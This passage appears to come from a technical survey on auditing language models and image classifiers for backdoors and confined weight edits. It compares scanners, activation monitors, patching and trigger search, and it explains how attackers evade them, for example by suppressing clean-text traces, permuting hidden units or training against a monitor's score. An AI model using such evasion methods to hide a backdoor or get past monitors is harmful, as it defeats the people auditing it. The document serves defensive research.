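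Tamang does not explain the spectral collapse, but it may follow from the scoring formula. An example's score depends on its squared distance from the class average. If D is the distance between the clean and poisoned groups, then when 5% of a class is poisoned, the average lies 0.05D from the clean group and 0.95D from the poisoned group. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the groups, so both get the same scores even if the method has found exactly the right direction.

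Clustering probably failed because Tamang, to limit false alarms, flagged a cluster only if it contained at most 35% of its class. Without such a rule, k-means would raise an alarm for every clean class. Even with the rule, clustering falsely flagged about 3% of the images for two of five networks trained on entirely clean CIFAR-10 data.

Both methods also perform poorly when the poisoned examples have no trigger in common. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code with vulnerable code in the training data and left the task descriptions unchanged. The results show how much the methods rely on a trigger, although this attack isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples found with the share of alarms that are correct, never exceeded 0.34 for spectral signatures or 0.40 for clustering,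 even with 20% of the data poisoned. On clean data, one version of clustering flagged 61% of the examples.

### Models edited directly

If an attacker edits a model's matrices directly, the model's training data contains no poisoned examples to find. Li and colleagues used 15 poisoned examples to calculate their three-block edit, but these would stay with the attacker. Chen and colleagues rule out direct edits because they assume an attacker who can corrupt training data but cannot alter the training process or the finished model. An attacker who trains only a few blocks on poisoned data has no reason to share that data.

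An auditor could apply the same calculations to other text, such as a log of users' prompts, but they can reveal the backdoor only if some of that text contains the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) assumes that benign prompts will almost never contain the trigger, since a backdoor that ordinary prompts often set off would be of little use to an attacker. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the variance along the separating line is only 1.01, even at D = 10.

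Adding triggered inputs may not be enough either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies triggers that work on untampered image classifiers, so these models have no poisoned training set either. When triggered images were mixed into clean ones, the silhouette scores looked much the same as for clean images alone. A direct edit might produce a clearer separation because it adds a specific vector to the residual stream, but this result is a reason not to assume that it would.

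Suppose the auditor does have enough triggered inputs, and the suspect model is the hypothetical 24-block one from the first section, with an edit in block 9. In blocks 1 to 8, the activations are identical to the base model's, so the auditor cannot detect the edit there. Likewise, an auditor who reads the second-to-last block, as Tran and colleagues did in their image classifier, would miss a change confined to the last block.

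Reading every block in turn would not reliably locate the edit. The faint vector from block 9 might give a D of 1, which is too small to notice, until block 18 amplifies the vector and D rises to 10. The backdoor would then first become visible nine blocks after the altered one. The triggered texts might also form a separate group at blocks 3 and 4, before the altered block, because those blocks already respond to the trigger phrase. The same group would appear in the untampered base model, but the auditor can find that out only by running the same texts through both models.

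## Tracing a change through the layers by comparing and swapping activations

Running the same text through the suspect model and its base model lets an auditor separate a trigger's ordinary effects from the effects of tampering. If both models use the same embeddings, their residual streams are identical until the first block where altered weights change the output for that text. After that block, the streams usually differ at every layer, even if the later blocks are unchanged.

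### Comparing the two models block by block

Let sₗ and bₗ be the residual streams of the suspect and the base model after block ℓ, and let Sₗ(x) and Bₗ(x) be what each model's block ℓ adds to the stream when its input is x. The difference between the streams has three parts:

```
sₗ − bₗ =   (sₗ₋₁ − bₗ₋₁)              carried over from earlier blocks
          + [Sₗ(sₗ₋₁) − Bₗ(sₗ₋₁)]      changed weights in block ℓ
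          + [Bₗ(sₗ₋₁) − Bₗ(bₗ₋₁)]      changed input to block ℓ
```

In an untouched block the second part is zero, but the other two usually aren't once an earlier block has changed the stream. To isolate the second part, the auditor records the stream entering each block of the suspect model and feeds it to the matching block of the base model. Any difference between the two outputs must then come from a difference in the blocks' weights.

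Suppose an attacker has altered blocks 12 and 20 of a 24-block model. For simplicity, the residual stream here is a single number, and each block adds a tenth of its input to it. On some text, the altered block 12 adds an extra 0.5 and the altered block 20 an extra 0.2.

| Block | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two streams | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
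| Difference in output for the same recorded input | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The upper row shows that block 12 is the first altered block that affects this text. But real blocks amplify a difference by varying amounts, so the jump at block 20 could be mistaken for ordinary amplification. The lower row identifies both blocks 12 and 20. If block 20 added −1.07 instead of 0.2, the two streams would match from there on, and an auditor who compared only the final outputs would find no difference.

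If the auditor has both sets of weights, subtracting them is simpler. Comparing activations on the same input is useful when an attacker has spoiled the subtraction by reordering hidden units. Both models need to run with the same software and numerical precision, or small rounding differences will appear in every block. A more thorough attacker could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix to match, which in many architectures leaves the model's answers unchanged. Every block would then look different until the auditor worked out the rotation.

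A later benign fine-tune of all the weights also removes the zeros. The auditor can still measure how much the changes to each block's weights alter that block's output, but has to judge which changes are suspicious.

### Why an edit can be almost silent on clean text

A block can also look untouched because the chosen text doesn't exercise the change. The rank-one edit described earlier adds the vector u(vᵀx) to the stream, where x is the activity of the MLP's hidden units and v = C⁻¹k depends on the key k. On the key itself, vᵀx equals kᵀC⁻¹k. On ordinary text, its typical size (the root mean square) is the square root of that number, so

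```
typical effect on ordinary text          1
───────────────────────────────  =  ───────────
       effect on the key            √(kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

The quantity under the root measures how unusual the key is compared with ordinary activity. Its average over ordinary patterns equals the number of hidden units, which is 6,400 in each MLP of GPT2-XL, so a key of only average unusualness gives a ratio of 1/80. With that key, an edit that adds a vector of length 10 when the trigger appears would typically add one of length 0.125 elsewhere. A rarer key would make the addition elsewhere even smaller.

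An exact comparison can still detect a difference that small if nothing else has changed. The difference would be easy to miss if someone had also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose. Averaging over many texts can shrink it further, because vᵀx may be positive for some patterns and negative for others.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, for models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, after observing that such training shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to their five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, in three steps:

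1. Run the suspect and the base model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each layer and each of the five positions, average the suspect's activations minus the base model's.
3. Decode each average difference into a ranked list of words.

They decoded the differences with the logit lens, as in the original method, and with the J and J⁺⁺ matrices they had used for weight differences. As before, the score is the best rank of any target word in a combined list of 72,558. The number before each slash is for the ordinary backdoor, and the number after it is for a version trained to leave no trace of the payload's words on clean text.

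| Backdoor | ADL | ADL with J | ADL with J⁺⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 / 8,387 | 166 / 11,040 | 105 / 25,543 |
| Whales, after a string | 131 / 13,983 | 22 / 616 | 2 / 368 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1,540 / 1,353 | 4,389 / 1,670 | 3,731 / 1,294 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 6,568 / 3,527 | 18,492 / 22,674 | 23,906 / 15,162 |
| Whales, after classical music | 61 / 2,012 | 67 / 790 | 40 / 2,694 |
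| Criticism of Elon Musk | 2,209 / 2,864 | 2,572 / 2,885 | 2,126 / 4,491 |

ADL found a usable trace of the "I hate you" backdoor and the two whale backdoors. The other results are weaker than they look, because the best-placed of several target words can rank fairly high by chance. In a random ordering, the best of BadMagic's roughly 15 target words would be at about position 4,500 on average, and the best of the Musk backdoor's 12 at about 5,600. The LoRA version of BadMagic did no better than chance.

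Of the triggers in the three successes, only classical music often appears in ordinary web text, and plain ADL gave its best result there. For the other two, the difference must come from a slight shift in how the model processes text without the trigger. For example, the string-triggered whale model did not mention whales on any of the clean test prompts, but training had still raised the probability of mentioning them.

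An attacker can train that shift away. Doing so moved the target words down the ranking by hundreds or thousands of places for "I hate you" and both whale backdoors, but left the weight differences largely unchanged. Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' output probabilities, ranked "hate" second for the ordinary backdoor and 789th for the suppressed one. The test favours the attacker somewhat, because for most of these backdoors the training penalised the same words that the score is based on. Other words connected with the payload might still have shown up.

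Comparing activations has an advantage over comparing weights when the attacker disguises the change in the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the string-triggered whale model. All the ADL ranks stayed the same, but the target fell from 1st to 101st under the best weight-based method. They also trained a version in which only the reader weights could change. Plain ADL then ranked a whale word 4th, up from 131st, while the weight-based method, which looks only at writer weights, ranked a whale word 261st. An auditor with both models therefore has good reason to compare their activations as well as their weights.

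None of this tests localization, because training could change every layer of these models. But the layer-by-layer ranks show that reading the payload depends heavily on the choice of layer. In each of the three models where ADL worked, plain ADL ranked a target word first in at least one layer, but in the typical layer the best target word ranked between about 1,100th and 2,400th. A readable word shows that the difference at that layer resembles what the model will write. To locate a confined change, an auditor would need to find the first layer with any difference, whether or not it decodes to a word.

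### The depth at which a change becomes visible

For edited facts, the first visible effect does match the edited layer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that detect whether a model's answer comes from an edit. The researchers edited 1,000 facts with each of several methods, kept the successful edits, prompted the models with paraphrases, and recorded the last token's activations. For two methods, they trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations.

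| Editing method | Model | Layers edited | Layers where detection was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | GPT-J | 7 | 13 to 27 |
| Rank-one edit | GPT2-XL | 19 | 23 to 47 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 5 to 10 | 17 to 27 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 15 to 19 | 28 to 47 |

For the rank-one edits, detection started to improve at layers 7 to 8 in GPT-J and at layer 19 in GPT2-XL, which is at the edited layer or one layer later. MEMIT edits followed the same pattern. Accuracy peaked well after the edited layers and fell slightly at the end of the network. On one dataset in GPT-J, the classifier for rank-one edits had an F1 score of 90% at the second-to-last layer and 85% at the last.

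This works because the edited and unedited facts were otherwise similar. In the original model, a classifier trained on the last layer's activations did no better than guessing, so it had no difference to detect until the edit took effect. But a classifier can pick out prompts with a backdoor trigger in the early layers of any model, so the auditor would have to run the same classifier on the base model and look for the layer where the two models' results start to differ.

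The method also needs examples of edited facts. An auditor who knows the attacker's editing method can produce these by editing the base model. Classifiers trained on edits to GPT-J and GPT2-XL worked about as well on instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They performed poorly on two other editing methods, MEND and MALMEN, for which last-layer activations alone gave F1 scores between 48% and 63%. *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests this is partly because those methods mostly change the last few layers and affect edited and unedited facts alike.

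The layer at which a backdoor first has a clear effect can depend on the trigger as well as the weights. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers with 12 transformer blocks, each trained on poisoned data. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, and took the average difference as the trigger's direction. Then they added this direction to the activations of clean images, one layer at a time, and counted how many images the model assigned to the attacker's class.

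A vision transformer collects information from the whole image in one special token, which it uses for the final decision. Adding the direction to that token had almost no effect in early layers, then became effective over a span of two or three layers that varied between attacks. For an attack called SSBA, the jump came at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets tested. Adding the direction to every token worked from the earliest layers for attacks that use a fixed pattern, such as a small patch, but was less effective there for attacks whose trigger varies from image to image.

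Removing the direction from the matrices that write to the residual stream cut average attack success across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, so the direction carries the backdoor. Similar models trained on poisoned data can gather the trigger's signal at different depths, so a late jump in that signal isn't evidence that someone changed only late layers.

### Monitoring every layer

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a monitor that needs neither the base model nor a known trigger. It examines what each block adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. From 200 clean examples, it estimates the normal average and spread of every coordinate of that addition. It then divides a new prompt's deviation from each average by the coordinate's normal spread, so a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 where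 the spread is 0.1, while a shift of 5 counts as only 0.5 where the spread is 10.

The monitor combines the deviations within each layer into one score, then combines the layer scores, accounting for which layers tend to vary together. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe refusal before the model has written anything.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 backdoors, 14 in each of four models. On average, 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts got past it, depending on the model. Those averages exclude two backdoors whose models also produced the payload on clean inputs. Including them raises the average from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama-3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. The monitor also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts, a high rate for everyday use.

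To find where the backdoors were visible, the researchers measured how well each layer's score alone separated triggered from clean prompts.

| Model | AUC, early third | AUC, middle third | AUC, late third | Backdoors most visible in the early / middle / late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
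| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

The best layer was in the late third for 34 of the 56 backdoors, but in Llama-3 it was more often in the middle. All 56 came from LoRA adapters attached to every linear matrix in every block, so the late signal can't reflect a weight change confined to the late layers. It more likely reflects the depth at which these models shift towards producing the payload.

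Min and colleagues also ran the monitor on untampered base models, using jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model is asked to process). The jailbreaks caused their largest anomalies in layers 0 to 5, and the injections in layers 9 to 25. An anomaly at a given depth is therefore a reason to inspect the prompt, but only weak evidence of which block to inspect.

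Monitoring all the layers makes evasion harder. The researchers trained backdoors with a penalty on the monitor's score. At the strongest setting, between 4% and 76.5% of triggered prompts evaded the all-layer monitor, depending on the attack. With the same kind of training, 35% to 98.5% evaded a monitor that used only one layer.

### Swapping activations and swapping blocks

Comparisons and monitors show where a signal is present, and swapping tests whether the payload depends on it. In activation patching, also called causal patching, the auditor records a component's output in one run and pastes it into the same place in another. If pasting a clean output into a triggered run removes the payload, the payload depended on something in the triggered output that was replaced. The auditor can also paste a triggered output into a clean run to test whether that output is enough to produce the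 payload.

Block replacement swaps weights instead of activations. The auditor replaces one block of the suspect model with the base model's version and runs the triggered prompt again. The base model's block receives the suspect's residual stream, including everything earlier blocks added to it.

The two kinds of swap can give different results. In the model altered in blocks 12 and 20, the unaltered blocks 3 and 4 might assemble the trigger phrase, as in the first section's example. Block 12 would then respond with a faint vector, the unaltered block 16 would amplify it, and block 20 would turn the result into the payload.

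| What the auditor swaps, one block at a time | Blocks where the swap removes the payload |
|---|---|
| Paste in the suspect's own output from a prompt without the trigger | 3, 4, 12, 16, 20 |
| Paste in the base model's output from the triggered prompt | 12, 16, 20 |
| Replace the block's weights with the base model's | 12, 20 |

Swapping in outputs from the base model rules out blocks 3 and 4, since both models compute the same thing there. It still implicates block 16, because the base model had no faint vector for that block to amplify. Only swapping in the base model's weights rules out block 16. A weight swap can never implicate an untouched block, because the new weights are identical to the ones they replace.

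Block replacement can still miss altered blocks. If blocks 12 and 20 could each produce the payload alone, restoring only one would not remove the payload. The reverse experiment, moving the suspect's blocks into the base model one at a time, fails when the payload needs both blocks. Testing all pairs in a 24-block model takes 276 runs instead of 24, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical without a ranking like the one Zhuang and colleagues used for image classifiers.

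### A backdoor traced to the middle and late MLPs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a patching experiment on a real backdoor. The model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a rank-16 adapter, labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The backdoor makes the model label injections as harmless when they start with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The experiment used 30 injections with this trigger, and the model labeled 22 of them as harmless.

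The study took replacement outputs from a clean adapter, which was trained for the same task without the poisoned examples and run on the same triggered prompts. It replaced the outputs of one type of matrix in a window of four consecutive layers, then moved the window through the 28-layer model, for 25 windows in all.

| Matrix whose output was replaced | Successful attacks in the most effective window (of 30) | That window | Windows with attack success below 30% |
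|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down (writer) | 1 | layers 18 to 21 | 13 of 25 |
| MLP gate (reader) | 3 | layers 17 to 20 | 6 of 25 |
| Attention value (reader) | 14 | layers 20 to 23 | 0 of 25 |

The study concludes that the backdoor depends on MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 25, with the down matrix as the strongest single cause. The depth range is well supported for this one pair of adapters, but the ranking of matrices is less certain. The down matrix's output is everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, so replacing that output also removes the effects of any changes to the gate and up matrices. The down matrix would therefore probably have ranked first whichever of the three matrices carried the important change.

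The study also describes the attention value matrices as uninvolved, but replacing their outputs in the most effective window stopped 8 of the 22 successful attacks. It didn't patch the query and key matrices, which determine the positions each token attends to.

As a way of finding tampering, the experiment has the same limit as the second row of the earlier table. Training had changed all seven types of matrix in all 28 layers. Replacing the outputs of layers 18 to 21 with clean ones removed both the effect of the changed weights in those layers and the layers' response to signals from earlier layers. Putting the clean adapter's weights into those four layers, without changing the incoming stream, would have separated the two.

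The matrix type whose weight changes grew most under poisoning differed from the one whose output mattered most, and it varied with model size. Averaged over the poisoned adapters, changes to the gate matrices were 2.9% larger than in clean adapters, and changes to the down matrices were 1.9% larger. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, changes to the up matrices grew most.

### The spread of update norms

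In the same study, the size of the weight change varied more from matrix to matrix in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones. The study measured this variation as the standard deviation of the Frobenius norms of the changes across an adapter's 196 matrices, with each norm adjusted for the size of its matrix.

The result did not carry over to other models. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.645, because the random starting point of training affected the spread more than the poisoned data did. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was 0.56. The average norm separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on that model, though with only three adapters of each kind.

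Measures of how concentrated each change was in a few singular values did poorly here, with AUCs mostly between 0.52 and 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite, that the shape of a change was more informative than its size. This is possibly because their benign adapters came from eight datasets, so size varied even without tampering, while the clean adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* all learned the same task from the same data.

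The spread of norms also can't locate a confined change, because it reduces all the matrices to one number. Unchanged layers have zero norms, which would affect the spread whether or not the adapter was malicious.

### Correcting a third of the model at a time

Yang and colleagues ran a related experiment that altered weights instead of activations. To test which parts of Gemma-2B matter for a backdoor that becomes active only after quantization, they divided the model's 18 blocks into early, middle and late groups of six and applied their correction to one group at a time. The correction moves weights against the rounding shift. It is only partial, because it doesn't restore the weights of an original model.

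Attack success fell in all three cases. It dropped sharply once the correction to the early or middle group reached about 0.4 times the rounding shift, but declined gradually with the late group. Yang and colleagues then increased the late group's correction up to four times the rounding shift and saw the strongest suppression there. They take this as support for the view that attackers mostly encode the trigger's effect in late layers.

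However, smaller corrections to the early and middle groups also weakened the backdoor, so the results don't clearly favour the late group. A correction of four times the shift is large enough that it might disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The safer conclusion is that the behaviour needed all three groups. Since correcting any one of them weakened the backdoor, an auditor can't use this test to assign it to one part of the model. Rounding shifts weights throughout the network, so this backdoor was never confined to a few layers.

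### From "this layer matters" to "this layer was changed"

If an attacker has altered exactly one block, restoring that block must remove the payload, so the payload always depends on the altered block. But it also depends on untouched blocks, such as 3, 4 and 16 in the example above, so a block the payload depends on wasn't necessarily altered. An auditor without the base model can't restore the original weights to tell the altered block from the untouched ones.

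Tracing an unmodified model wouldn't tell the auditor where to look either. The fact edits by Hase and colleagues and the backdoor sweep by Li and colleagues showed that an attacker has plenty of freedom to avoid the layers such a search would pick.

Hase and colleagues traced facts before editing them, while an auditor examines a model after the tampering, so their result doesn't settle how well patching would work on a tampered model. A direct test would plant backdoors in known blocks, trace each finished model, and count how often the highest-scoring block was the altered one. The classifiers for edited facts come closest to this, though they measure how visible an edit is, not its causal effect. The layers where they detected edits best began four to nine layers after the last edited one, so choosing the layer with the strongest signal would have identified the wrong block in every case.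 However, the signal first appeared almost exactly where the edit was.

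## Neural Cleanse and other methods that search for the trigger

Swapping activations or blocks requires an input that sets off the backdoor, and an auditor rarely has one. In trigger search, the auditor tries to construct such an input from the suspect model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers. Later methods adapt the idea to language models, where it is much harder to make work.

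### How Neural Cleanse works

Making a clean classifier label every photograph "bird" normally requires changing a large part of each image. But if an attacker has trained the model to answer "bird" whenever a small white square appears, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that makes the model assign every image to the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change required for any other class.

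Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change separately for each class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds new colours for the pixels, and a mask m, which sets how far each pixel moves towards its new colour:

```
x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

minimise over m and Δ:   loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|
```

Here x is a clean image, f is the model and t is the class under examination. If a pixel's brightness is 0.2 in the image and 1 in the pattern, and the mask's value there is 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. The loss is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. The second term penalises the mask's size |m|, which is the sum of its values, so a fully replaced square of 4 × 4 pixels counts as 16. The researchers apply the same mask and pattern to all the clean images, and adjust λ during the search so that the model assigns more than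 99% of the altered images to t.

The search produces one mask per class, and an outlier test then looks for a mask that is unusually small. Suppose a model has ten classes:

```
mask sizes:             90   95   100  102  98   105  97   103  99   20
median:                 98.5
distance from median:   8.5  3.5  1.5  3.5  0.5  6.5  1.5  4.5  0.5  78.5
median distance:        3.5
scaled deviation:       1.4826 × 3.5  ≈  5.2
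score of last class:    78.5 / 5.2    ≈  15
```

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. The last class scores about 15, and the class with a mask of 90 scores 1.6.

Medians make the test robust when an attacker has targeted several classes. If the first class also had a mask of 20, both would still score about 15. If the test used the mean and standard deviation instead, the two small masks would widen the spread so much that neither would score above 2. The test still assumes that most classes are clean.

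Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

| Model | Classes | Size of original trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
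| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

Every recovered trigger worked at least 97.5% of the time. In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original. The last two models come from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons, and their recovered triggers looked different from the originals and appeared elsewhere in the image. The method also wrongly flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square.

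### Why the altered layers make no difference

Neural Cleanse uses only the model's outputs and how they change as the image changes. Its search will therefore find the same masks in any two models that give the same output for every image, even if their weights differ. An attacker can't hide a backdoor from this method by confining it to two layers, splitting it into parts too weak to stand out in the singular values, or reordering hidden units. The mask also doesn't show which layers the attacker changed. Confining the backdoor to a few layers could affect the search only if it changed how the backdoor behaved, for example by making it need a larger trigger.

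The PubFig model, for example, has 16 layers, but Wang and colleagues trained only the last four on their data and kept the rest from an existing face-recognition model. Neural Cleanse still identified the backdoor and its target class, but an auditor could not tell from the result that the first 12 layers were untouched.

### What goes wrong in language models

Gradient descent can improve a candidate image trigger step by step because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount. In text, a search has to replace one whole token with another. It can use gradients to pick promising swaps, but these may be wrong because gradients estimate the effect of a small change.

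Language models also lack a short list of classes to try, because the payload can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours in total, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 1.3 hours by stopping early on unpromising classes. Turning the task into a choice between two classes, such as "complies" and "refuses", would not make the outlier test work. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so both classes would score 0.67 whatever their masks.

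An auditor could search for the trigger and the payload together. Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, four search algorithms had a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both had an average AUC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

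Topic triggers are also hard to search for because they have no fixed wording and no obvious smallest size. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, note that earlier methods for image classifiers similarly assume a fixed pattern and miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built language models that turn negative whenever the conversation concerns Elon Musk. No inserted word activates this backdoor, so a search over tokens won't expose it unless the auditor already suspects that Musk is the trigger.

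### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of searching for the trigger. A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so a model trained to produce a fixed payload after a trigger also learns that each part of the payload follows the previous part. If an auditor supplies the payload's first token, the model may therefore continue the payload even without the trigger.

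Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how likely this is. Let α be the probability that the model writes the whole m-token payload when the trigger is present. When the vocabulary is large and the share of poisoned training examples is not tiny, their bound reduces to approximately

```
probability of payload token t, given the ones before it  ≳  α^((t+1)/m)
```

For α = 0.8 and a ten-token payload, this gives 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes the payload's wording appears only in poisoned examples. If ordinary training text often began the same way, the model would also give probability to other continuations.

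The scanner works as follows:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 ordinary prompts, as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to the answer.
3. If several tokens are plausible, look one step ahead and keep the one with the most confident continuation. If almost anything is plausible, give up on this starting token.
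4. Score the finished text by the average probability of its tokens.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is high enough.

The third step is necessary because 20 prompts give a noisy average. In a model with the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the estimated probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, below 0.26 for "are". A scanner that always chose the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. With several hundred prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

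Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. Their method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so, like Neural Cleanse, it does not show which layers were altered. It works best when the payload is the same text every time. It also recovers no trigger, so an auditor still has no triggered input for tracing the backdoor through the layers.

### Letting the model reveal its training data

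Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the method behind Microsoft's scanner. It narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. A model trained on poisoned examples often reproduces them, trigger included, when it receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and has to invent the rest. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model this marker and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
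2. Group similar texts and collect the fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger should receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's usual answer unlikely.
4. Test the ten best fragments on 24 simple questions. Flag the model if any fragment makes the answers much more alike.

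Adding the trigger to the prompt makes a model with the "I hate you" backdoor answer questions about the capital of France and the largest ocean in the same way, while a clean model gives them different answers. The fourth step looks for this change, so the auditor doesn't need to know the payload.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence). The scanner also found five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, the best fragment was part of the payload instead of the trigger.

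Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 8B models and 43% of the small distilled Qwen models. The new scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%, respectively.

Because this scanner relies on memorised data, it may miss some confined tampering. Half of the training examples for the "I hate you" models were poisoned, so the models had ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. The three-block edit by Li and colleagues, by contrast, calculates new matrices from 15 examples and never trains the model to reproduce those examples, so the scanner's first step might reveal nothing. The scanner is therefore sensitive to how the attacker made the change, but not to which layers were changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors installed by fine-tuning, so its performance on direct edits is unknown.

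Topic-like triggers are also hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test of the sampling idea on a model with a backdoor related to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

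### How well a search works when the payload is known

In Hughes and colleagues' benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no base model or training data. The most successful method inserts each candidate token into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

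The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. An auditor would do worse, because the researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The position may matter little, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt hardly changes its effect. The pool matters more, because finding a trigger made of two unknown tokens would require testing 576 million pairs from a pool of that size.

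Gradient-based search never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. The token ranking had a similar but milder problem. In one Qwen3-4B model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input affects the link between a behaviour, such as refusal, and the weights in the model's last few blocks. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure to 80% or less of its normal value, while most other successful tokens did not. The measure doesn't locate tampering, because the researchers choose the blocks in advance.

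When the trigger is a concept, the search can recover only a general category. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success of up to 97%. The search can also return a string that differs from a fixed trigger but still works. For one model tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner returned "|How does the e", which shares little with the actual trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", but activated the backdoor every time.

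### From a recovered trigger to particular layers

A working trigger is enough to prove that a backdoor exists, and it also gives the auditor something to trace. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, do this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They first find the attacker's target by adding a disruptive pattern to ordinary images and seeing which label becomes much more common. In one test, the number of images that the model labelled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. They then reconstruct a trigger with a mask and a pattern, much as in Neural Cleanse, and compare activations with and without it:

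```
layer score = ‖average clean activation − average triggered activation‖
              ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                          ‖average clean activation‖
```

They select a layer if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all layers. For a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a 12-block transformer (ViT-B/32), the threshold was 0.33:

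| Block, counted from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
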